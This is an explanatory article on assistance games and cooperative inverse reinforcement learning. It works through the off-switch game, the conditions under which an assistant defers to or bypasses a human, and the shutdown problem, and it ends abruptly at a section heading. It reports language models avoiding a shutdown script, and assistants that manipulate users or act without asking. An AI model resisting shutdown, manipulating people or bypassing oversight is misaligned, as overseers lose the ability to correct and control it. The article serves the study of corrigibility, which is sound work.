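# Simplifying assumptions in working assistance-game and reward-inference systems

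## Assistance games, reward inference and the cost of solving them exactly

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing what the person wants. Its two players, a human and an assistant (called a robot in many papers), act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. The assistant has to infer this from the human's behaviour and start helping before the inference is complete. AI safety researchers became interested in the model because, in theory, an assistant that is unsure of the goal and gains only when the human gains has reason to ask questions, observe the human and accept correction.

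The assistant must estimate a person's reward function from their behaviour, choices or corrections (reward inference) and choose good actions while that estimate is still uncertain (planning). Each requires a lot of computation, and together they require so much that working systems solve simplified versions of the game.

### A kitchen with two recipes

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small but complete example of an assistance game. A person and an assistant are cooking together. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) but cannot directly tell the assistant which. At each turn, each of them adds one unit of an ingredient or nothing. They each get a reward of 1 if they make the recipe the person wants, and 0 otherwise.

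The state of this world is the count of each ingredient on the counter. Each player has four actions: bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so at γ = 0.9 a meal finished one turn from now is worth 0.9 and one finished two turns from now is worth 0.81. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a world like this one, with states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the actions.

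The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward a player can expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the person wants a sandwich, the counter holds one meat and one bread, and the assistant is idle. Adding bread finishes the sandwich and has a Q-value of 1. Waiting now and adding the bread next turn has a Q-value of 0.9. Adding tomatoes has a Q-value of 0, because nobody can take them out.

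The assistant does not know the recipe, so it carries a belief, a probability for each possibility, which starts here at one half each. Bayes' rule updates the belief: multiply the old probability of each recipe by the chance that a person wanting that recipe would have acted as she did, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. The chances come from a human model, a rule for how likely each action is under each possible goal. Malik and colleagues consider a person who cooks as if she were alone. At the start, if she wants a sandwich, she picks bread or meat with equal chance, and if she wants soup she picks evenly among all three ingredients. The assistant sees her add bread:

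P(sandwich | bread) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 0.6

That is weak evidence. Tomatoes would have settled the matter, since nobody making a sandwich adds them.

The same actions carry different information under a different human model. When Malik and colleagues solved the game for both players jointly, the person who wanted soup added tomatoes at once, and the person who wanted a sandwich did nothing on the first turn. Waiting would not help her if she were cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer that she doesn't want soup, because she would have added tomatoes if she did. The meal isn't delayed, because the assistant adds the meat on the first turn and both players add bread on the second. A human who acts partly to teach is called a pedagogic human, and an assistant that interprets her actions as meant to teach is called a pragmatic assistant. In simulations with three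 ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the jointly planned pair made the right dish every time, while the pair whose human planned as if cooking alone failed up to half the time.

### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work uses. The name, usually shortened to CIRL, is an older term for the same game. A game consists of:

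- S, the set of world states, which both players see;
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, also called the hypothesis space;
- r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive when the true parameters are θ;
- P_0(s, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters that both players know;
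- γ, the discount factor.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from the prior. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout. At every step both players observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and collect the same reward. In the kitchen, Θ has two members, the sandwich and the soup, but the definition also allows a more complex θ. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that in a programming task θ could be the set of tests the finished code should pass.

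A solution is a pair of policies, π_H for the human and π_R for the assistant, that makes the expected shared return as large as possible:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + … ]

Here r_t is the shared reward at step t, and the expectation is over the prior, the randomness of the world and any randomness in the policies. The human's policy may depend on θ, while the assistant's may depend only on what it has observed.

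No term in this formula rewards teaching or learning directly. The human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn because a better-informed assistant increases the return they share. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains the word *cooperative* by the human's incentive to behave informatively so that the assistant becomes more helpful.

Defining a solution as the best pair of policies implicitly makes a large assumption, that the human and the assistant can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both actors in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". A real person has not agreed with the assistant on a code, such as doing nothing to mean a sandwich. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, later studied an assistant that helps a person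 choose among options of unknown value. Purely communicative strategies could learn optimally in that setting, but they could also do arbitrarily badly when the person's encoding of information did not match the assistant's decoding.

### Passive inference and training on ratings

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) predates the assistance game and supplies many of its methods. An IRL algorithm takes a record of behaviour, assumes it was optimal or nearly so, and returns a reward function that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to using IRL alone to align a machine with a person. The easier one to resolve is that the robot might pursue the learned reward on its own behalf. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not try to get coffee for itself. An assistance game avoids this problem because the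 assistant's objective is to maximise the human's reward from the start.

The more serious objection is that IRL assumes the demonstrator ignores the learner. In a toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the assistant watches, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But every expert acting alone with θ below one half makes two staples, so the assistant concludes that she probably likes staples much more than paperclips and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead made one of each, in a game where that signals near-indifference, the assistant would make 50 of each, worth 50. She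 would lose 0.02 on her own two items and gain 4.1 on the assistant's.

Her best strategy is therefore to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an isolated expert would do so only when θ is exactly one half. At the lower end of the range, making one of each and then 50 more of each is worth 51, which equals 92(1 − θ), the value of making two staples and then 90 more. Demonstrators who understand the learner thus have good reason to break IRL's assumption that they act as they would in isolation.

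Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) departs further from the assistance game. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements, then train the assistant to produce outputs that score well. The human only supplies data from outside the task, whereas in an assistance game she takes part in it, and the assistant's return depends on her actual θ regardless of how she might rate the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training for highly rated single responses discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions or hedging, because it gives the assistant no reason to stay uncertain about the user's goal.

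Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student from 2017, recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that by 2022 the default had nevertheless become RLHF, which trains a reward model on human preferences, with no human acting alongside the AI. Chan thinks this happened because assistance games were "just too hard to directly apply to large models" and to complicated settings. Chan also found the formalism unfruitful as theory, a more serious problem that faster computers would not solve.

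### Origins

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published a short account of a model of assistance in 2007, before the term "assistance game" was in use. In their model, the hidden part of the world is the person's goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), by the same group, gives the full account and calls the model a hidden-goal MDP. At the start of an episode, a person picks one goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant sees the world and the person's actions, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can always do nothing.

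In a hidden-goal MDP, the person follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one, and the assistant treats her as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a second player whose policy is also optimised. Without that change, the model gives her no incentive to teach the assistant, because a fixed policy does not adapt to how the assistant will interpret her actions.

Assistance problems are hard to solve exactly even when the human's behaviour is fixed. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. This holds even when every action has a certain outcome, a restriction that makes many related planning problems easier. The restriction does not help here because the person's behaviour can still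 be random. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game in which the hidden goal is one clause of the formula, the assistant sets some of the variables, and the person sets the others by coin flip. An assistant that always succeeds exists exactly when the formula is true.

Fern and colleagues call such games "quite pathological", since the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. People's actions in a kitchen reveal more about their goals. The proof rules out a fast method that works on every hidden-goal MDP, but fast methods may still exist for those in which the person's actions reveal the goal early enough to help.

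### The reduction to a POMDP, and its size

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a POMDP in which the hidden part is θ. If the human is also choosing her policy, there are two decision-makers with different information. Such problems are much harder to solve in general, and known algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

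Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the two-player game to a problem with one decision-maker, a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a decision rule, which is a table with one row for every possible goal. In the kitchen example, the rule might be to do nothing if she wants a sandwich and to add tomatoes if she wants soup. The human looks up the row for her own goal and acts. The coordinator can't observe θ, but it sees her action and knows the table, so it can update its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and any pair of policies in the original game has a matching policy in the POMDP with the same return. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief (and, for the human,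 on θ), so the assistant doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

The coordinator has to plan the whole table, including rows for goals the person does not have, because what an action reveals depends on what she would have done if her goal were different. The assistant can infer soup from tomatoes only if the sandwich row contains something other than tomatoes. The belief update therefore depends on the entire human policy as well as on the action the assistant saw, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

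The tables are also what makes the problem explode. With |A_H| human actions and |Θ| goals there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible tables, and each can accompany any of the assistant's actions, so the coordinator chooses at every step among

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

joint actions. The two-recipe kitchen has 4² × 4 = 64 of them. With ten recipes and the same four actions there are about 4.2 million. Five actions each and ten goals give 5¹⁰ × 5, or about 49 million per step, and doubling the goals to twenty gives roughly 480 trillion.

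Those choices cover a single step. A longer plan needs a first action and a continuation for each thing the human might do. In the two-recipe kitchen, the human has four possible actions, so there are 64 × 64⁴ two-step plans, a little over a billion, before the planner discards any. Malik and colleagues later removed the tables from the search by computing the human's best response directly. That still leaves a POMDP whose belief is a point in a continuous space, and each added goal adds a dimension to that space. Chan remembers the solvers of the time scaling very poorly with the size of the belief.

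### What an efficient learner can guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) shows a limit on how much a better algorithm could help with these problems. It studies a simplified game repeated over many rounds. In each round, the human sees a goal and takes one action, the assistant sees that action and takes one of its own, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The goal can change between rounds, but the full sequence is fixed before play begins.

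The learner is compared with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, meaning the pair that would have earned the most total reward had both players used it from the start. A learner achieves a fraction α if its average reward per round is at least α times that pair's average, minus a shortfall that vanishes reasonably fast as the rounds go by. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless RP = NP, no learner whose running time per round is polynomial in the numbers of goals and actions can achieve any fraction above 1 − 1/e, about 63%. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever giving a false yes. If RP equalled NP, which hardly anyone expects, thousands of problems that computer scientists believe intractable would have fast randomised solutions.

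The fraction 1 − 1/e comes from the maximum coverage problem, in which you choose k of many overlapping sets so that together they contain as many elements as possible. An obvious method is to repeatedly pick the set that adds the most new elements. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible answer, so after k picks at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap remains. This bound is a quarter for k = 2 and about 35% for k = 10, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. The method therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that beating this fraction in general is NP-hard.

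An assistance game can encode the maximum coverage problem. For example, a person has one of a hundred possible tastes and three buttons that only send signals. The assistant can serve any of a long list of set menus, each of which pleases some tastes and not others. With only three signals, the assistant will serve at most three different menus, so finding the best joint policy means finding the three menus that together please the most tastes. A learner that could get more than 63% of the best possible score in this game could do the same on maximum coverage.

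Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that reach 1 − 1/e, so the limit is tight. The algorithms rely mainly on the fact that the human's best reply is easy to compute once the assistant's policy is fixed, which leaves only the assistant's policies to search. There are exponentially many of these, but the search problem has diminishing returns, the property that makes the pick-the-best-addition approach work on coverage.

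The theorem is a worst-case result, and its hard instances give the person fewer signals than she has goals. If she had a separate signal for each goal, she could communicate her goal directly. In the original game, where one goal lasts for many steps, she can also use several turns to communicate what she cannot express in one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a fixed goal to future work. But a method that solved every assistance game would also have to solve the one-round games, so allowing longer interactions does not make a general and efficient exact solution possible.

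### Five simplifications

Designers of working systems make the problem smaller with five recurring simplifications, two of which make planning easier. The first is to use small, discrete sets of states and goals, so the designer lists in advance a limited number of situations and of things the person might want. Laidlaw and colleagues count around ten or fewer possible reward parameters in the earlier systems they survey. The second is to use a short horizon, so the planner considers only a few future steps, sometimes only one.

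The other three simplifications make inference easier. A reward that is linear in hand-chosen features is a weighted sum of measured properties, such as distance or terrain type, so the assistant only has to learn the weights. A Boltzmann-rational human picks better options more often than worse ones, and a single number, β, describes how reliably she does so. With a point estimate, the assistant keeps one best guess at the reward instead of a full belief, and acts as though that guess were correct.

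## The safety claims and the premises their proofs use

Supporters of assistance games make four safety claims for an assistant that plays the game well: it accepts correction, it seeks information when it is unsure what the person wants, it is cautious in situations where it does not know her preferences, and it gains nothing by deceiving her. Only the claim about correction has its own theorem. The other three rest on more general results or on informal argument.

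### Where each claim comes from

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that an assistant unsure of a rational person's preferences has no incentive to disable its off switch. The proof covers a single decision, in which the assistant can act, ask or shut itself down.

The claim about seeking information draws on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that getting free information before choosing never lowers the expected utility of a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, because she can still choose whatever she would have chosen without the information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with the argument that extends this to assistance. In an assistance game, one policy both learns the reward and acts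 on it, so asking a question is an action like any other, and the assistant takes it when the answer is worth having.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that real machines will meet Good's conditions. Designers might want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent sometimes prefers not to learn, because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard, so a practical agent will only approximate it. Neth points out that an agent that assigns any nonzero probability to updating wrongly can maximise expected utility by refusing free information in some situations.

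Caution has the least formal support. Uncertainty alone does not make an assistant cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with no way to learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the reward were the average over its belief. In a standard example from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, a plan would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. A cautious assistant would check with people first. An assistant that cannot learn more would carry out the plan whenever it expects the benefits to outweigh the objections. It would hold back in that case only if it could ask someone, so the argument for caution depends on the arguments for asking and deferring.

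The claim about deception follows informally from the shared reward: if the assistant misleads the human, she makes worse decisions and both of them lose. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, report that CIRL meets, in some toy problems, all the criteria for a correctable system that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, one of which is that the system must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. The work they cite for this is the off-switch game. That game gives the assistant no chance to lie, because the human already knows what the action is worth to her, so it can't show much about deception. (In games where the human sees only part of the world, Emmons and colleagues found in 2024 that an assistant can have reason to tamper with what she observes.)

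### The off-switch game

An assistant is considering one action, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to the human, and doing nothing is worth 0. She knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait, and then she either presses the off switch or lets the action go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

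| Assistant's choice | Human presses the switch | Human lets the action go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. The assistant's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting, minus the value of the better of its other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

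The expectations are over the assistant's belief. The assistant waits if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it acts when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative.

Waiting is only worthwhile if the human's decision depends on U. If the switch let the action through at random with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth pE[U]. This is never more than max(E[U], 0), so the assistant would have no reason to protect the switch.

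Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then collects all of the possible gains and none of the losses, and the incentive becomes

Δ = min( E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] )

The first term is the gain the assistant would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the loss it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the assistant assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best.

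This remains true when the assistant is nearly sure the action is good. In Russell's example, retold by Neth, an assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth between −40 and 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, the user approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. Neth then changes the range to between −10 and 90, which raises the expected value of booking outright to 40 and of asking to 40.5. The assistant still asks, but its incentive has fallen from 8 to 0.5, which leaves little room for human error.

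### A human who makes mistakes

Theorem 2 drops the assumption that the human is rational and assumes instead that the assistant's belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction)

A correction is a decision by the human that overrules the assistant's best guess. If μ is positive, the assistant would have acted, so she corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, it would have switched itself off, so she corrects it by letting the action go ahead.

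The formula comes from an identity for Gaussian variables, E[U π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. When μ is positive, subtracting max(μ, 0) leaves −μ(1 − E[π]) + σ²E[π′], where 1 − E[π] is the chance that she presses the switch. When μ is negative, max(μ, 0) is zero, so the expression stays the same, and E[π] is the chance that she lets the action go ahead.

The term |μ| Pr(correction) is the loss waiting would cause if her corrections were random. The other term is the gain from the corrections not being random. It multiplies the average of π′ by the variance of the assistant's belief, where π′ is the rate at which her probability of approving rises as the action gets better. Her judgement is therefore worth more to an assistant that is less certain.

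If μ = 1, the assistant expects the action to be mildly good. A rational human's π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so E[π′] is the belief's density at zero. With σ = 1, that density is 0.242 and she presses the switch with probability 0.159, so the value of waiting is Δ = 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.08. With σ = 2, the density is 0.176 and the probability is 0.309, so Δ = 4 × 0.176 − 0.309, or about 0.40, which is nearly five times as large.

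Now let the human be Boltzmann-rational, so that π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−βU)). (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the inverse of this β.) At β = 1, she picks the better of two options that differ by 1 only 73% of the time. With σ = 1, she presses the switch in about 30% of cases, although the action is harmful in only 16%. The formula gives 0.178 − 0.303, or about −0.13, and the assistant acts without asking. The incentive at other values, still with μ = 1, is:

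| Standard deviation of the belief | Rational human | β = 5 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The zero in the table is exact. For a Gaussian belief and a Boltzmann-rational human, the assistant waits when

β > 2|μ| / σ²

To see why, take μ to be positive and compare an action worth x with one worth −x. The Gaussian belief makes the good action e^(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the bad one. The human is e^(βx) times as likely to block the bad one as the good one. When β = 2μ/σ², the ratios are equal, so for every x the benefit she blocks by mistake cancels the harm she prevents. So an assistant with the same μ but half the standard deviation needs a human with four times the β before it will defer to her.

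An assistant sometimes shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the toddler's judgement is poor and the car has a fairly accurate estimate of what it should do.

A designer might try to guarantee deference by making the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with an assistant that gets a noisy reading of the user's preference. Inflating the assistant's uncertainty (σ) increased its incentive to defer (Δ), but the assistant produced the most value when σ matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and less as σ grew beyond that. The loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

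### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

Real beliefs need not be Gaussian, and people make mistakes that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the assistant's choice to five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good;
- g, its average value if it is good;
- h, the average harm if it is bad;
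- r₊, the probability that the human approves a good action;
- r₋, the probability that she blocks a bad one.

Acting at once is worth pg − (1 − p)h. Waiting is worth p r₊ g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)h, because she lets through some of the good actions and, by mistake, some of the bad ones. Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting beats acting when

(1 − p) r₋ h > p (1 − r₊) g

The left side is the expected harm she prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit she blocks by mistake. Switching off is worth 0, so waiting is better than switching off when the expected benefit of the good actions she approves is greater than the expected harm of the bad ones she approves.

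In Neth's second hotel booking, p = 0.9, g = 45 and h = 5. Neth supposes that the user's answer is misleading with a small probability ε, whichever way she really feels, perhaps because the assistant mishears her, she lies, or she is deceiving herself. Waiting then beats booking only if 0.5(1 − ε) > 40.5ε, which requires ε below about 1.2%. If her answer is misleading even one time in fifty, the assistant will book without consulting her. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant will do the same.

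The five-number formula multiplies the average stakes by the average error rate, which is correct only if the human's mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues therefore claim too much when they present the five numbers as sufficient for any belief and any kind of irrationality. A Boltzmann-rational human makes most of her mistakes where little is at stake, so the formula can make deference look worse than it is. For the case above with μ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 2, it gives an incentive of about −0.09, while the true value is 0.

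Wängberg and colleagues bring human error into standard game theory by treating an irrational person as a rational one who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises this setting as artificial and objects that the assistant in it never learns the person's preferences. The paper also allows for a person who can't rank the options at all, because her rationality is limited or because she has several utility functions in mind. The original proofs don't cover such a person, since they assume that every action has a single value U that she knows.

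### What the proof of deference assumes

Theorem 1 guarantees useful deference only under five premises:

- The human and the assistant share one reward. Her decision to press the switch then costs the assistant nothing that it values.
- The assistant's belief covers the truth. If it gives no probability to the action being harmful, its incentive to wait is zero, and the slightest doubt about her judgement leads it to act.
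- Her choices track her utility, and the assistant's human model reflects this. The expectation in Δ uses the assistant's own estimate of π, so a wrong estimate can stop it deferring to a perfectly reliable person.
- There is a single decision.
- Her use of the switch is the only source of information about U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worried about the reliance on a single source. If the assistant could learn U another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how information reaches the assistant and how well calibrated its belief is.

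As the assistant learns the person's preferences over many decisions, its uncertainty shrinks, and so does its incentive to wait. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that this may be acceptable if the assistant has learned her preferences perfectly. But if it has wrongly concluded that she loves vanilla ice cream, it may dismiss her request for chocolate as a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

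The hotel example also shows that deferring to someone, which means carrying out her decision, differs from learning from her, which means hearing her answer and then choosing freely. Suppose her answers are wrong 2% of the time and she rejects the booking. The assistant now thinks there is only about a 16% chance that she wants the hotel, but it would be worth so much to her if she did that booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. The assistant would therefore book anyway. Good's theorem still holds, because listening never makes the assistant worse off, but it does not give the user control. Neth objects more broadly that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers the task of specifying a person's preferences correctly. Once signals can mislead, whether the assistant defers depends on its prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

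The game also assumes that asking carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the main conclusions depend on this assumption. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one penalty for the assistant's question and another for the human's oversight. If the assistant asks and the human trusts it, the pair's payoff falls by the penalty for asking. If she steps in, they gain the value of her correction minus both penalties. In the Gaussian example with σ = 1 and a rational human, the assistant acts on its own if the penalty for asking exceeds 0.08.

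A less visible assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues removed it and found that an assistant may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, she wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

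| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best policy is to approve on 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an expected payoff of 1. The expected payoff rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She still approves only on 2.0, but she can now infer from being asked that the code is modern. The assistant bypasses her on legacy code because doing so serves her better on average, even though it sometimes runs code she would have stopped with full information.

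Garber and colleagues proved that if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. If the observations do add something, giving the human more information does not reliably make the assistant wait more. In a variant with three system versions, letting the human see the full version number instead of only its first digit raised the best expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant went from always waiting to waiting for only one of the two kinds of code. They also constructed games in which the assistant always waits, but almost never does once it can send one additional message. Better communication never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games, so a designer who looks only at performance would not notice that the assistant waits less.

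Finally, the human in the off-switch game has a button that does exactly what she wants, but in many tasks a person can correct the assistant only through her ordinary actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a person and a robot building one of two block shapes together. At one point, the shape she wants allows only one sensible move, a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone and picks evenly among the best moves, so it considers a side block twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the second. If the robot initially assigned probability b to the shape she wants, it updates to 2b/(1 + b) after seeing a side block, which is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. A robot more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build it whatever she does, and assuming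 that she is more rational does not help. A pragmatic robot, which expects her to choose moves that inform it, can take the side block as a clear signal and switch to the right shape at once.

Theorem 1 assumes only one of the five simplifications that working systems make, the short horizon, and it assumes the most extreme version, a single decision. The proof allows U to take any real value, so it doesn't need a small, discrete set of goals. It doesn't need a reward that is linear in features either, because it uses only the total value of one action. Theorem 1 does not use the Boltzmann model, and Theorem 2 holds for any smooth π. A point estimate is incompatible with the argument because it removes the uncertainty that gives the assistant a reason to wait.

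### When a CIRL agent is shutdown-aligned

Carey and Everitt study a more general problem, in which the assistant can influence the human before she decides whether to request shutdown. The assistant makes a first decision, the human makes her choice, and the assistant then makes a second decision, which may shut it down. She need not be rational or Boltzmann-rational.

Carey and Everitt separate two properties that the off-switch game does not distinguish. An assistant is *shutdown-aligned* if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human in expectation, given what she can observe. It is *shutdown-instructable* if it always shuts down on request, it ensures that she requests shutdown whenever she should, and shutting it down never leaves her worse off on average than a neutral baseline. The last condition, which they call caution, is meant to stop an assistant from making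 itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to switch it off.

Their running example is a chatbot whose user may or may not want to keep talking. If the chatbot manipulates her into saying the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she says, it shuts down exactly when it should. It is therefore shutdown-aligned, but she has no control over it. If she came to care about being obeyed, it would still disobey her.

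A CIRL agent is shutdown-aligned under four conditions:

- by the time of its second decision, it knows her values for certain from its observations;
- its decision reliably determines whether it shuts down;
- she never requests shutdown when continuing would be better;
- it knows everything that she observed before making her request.

These conditions do not make the assistant obedient. Carey and Everitt prove in a separate theorem that a shutdown-aligned assistant obeys the shutdown requests that actually arise, and ensures that the human makes them when she should, if four further conditions hold: the assistant must not shut down every time, its decision must determine shutdown, it must be cautious, and it must be uncertain enough about her values to think that shutdown could be right whenever she requests it or wrongly fails to. Caution is a premise of this theorem, so the theorem does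 not support the claim that assistance games produce caution.

The two sets of conditions are hard to satisfy together. An assistant that is certain of the human's values can still think shutdown might be right whenever she requests it, but only if her requests are never mistaken. Carey and Everitt accept that their assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances. In one of their examples, the optimal CIRL policy manipulates and harms the human if its prior about how she reports her preferences is wrong.

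### The shutdown problem reassessed

The off-switch game was a response to the worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how well established that worry is. Thorstad considers the case that matters most for existential risk, in which someone asks a machine to stop actions that would lead to catastrophe. Staying on may help with most goals taken one at a time, but an agent can have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would set back a lot of them. The usual argument therefore depends on further assumptions about what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them.

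Thorstad finds the experimental evidence limited too. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. The original experiment shows that models can resist shutdown while completing a task, but no significant harm depended on whether they complied.

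Thorstad draws on assistance games in responding to a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something unpleasant he has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request changes what an agent should believe, because people who ask for shutdown have probably noticed that something is wrong. If continuing might be catastrophic, even a modest change in belief can be enough to favour shutdown. Thorstad describes this as the lesson of CIRL.

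The hotel example shows how much this argument depends on the stakes. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant books without asking when the average harm from an unwanted booking is 5, but it would wait if that harm were above about 8.3. A possible catastrophe is a far larger harm, so it strongly favours deference, but only if the assistant gives the catastrophe some probability and its human model treats the human's request as informative. Thorstad allows that someone could defend the original worry by arguing that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them. An assistance game rules out indifference, because the assistant's only objective is the human's reward, but a wrong prior or a wrong human model can still leave the assistant confused.

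## Small, discrete sets of states and goals

The off-switch proof allows an action to be worth any amount to the person. The first systems that played longer assistance games could not handle that range, so they used a short list of goals, usually ten or fewer, and a world small enough for a planner to consider every state.

### Why the lists were short

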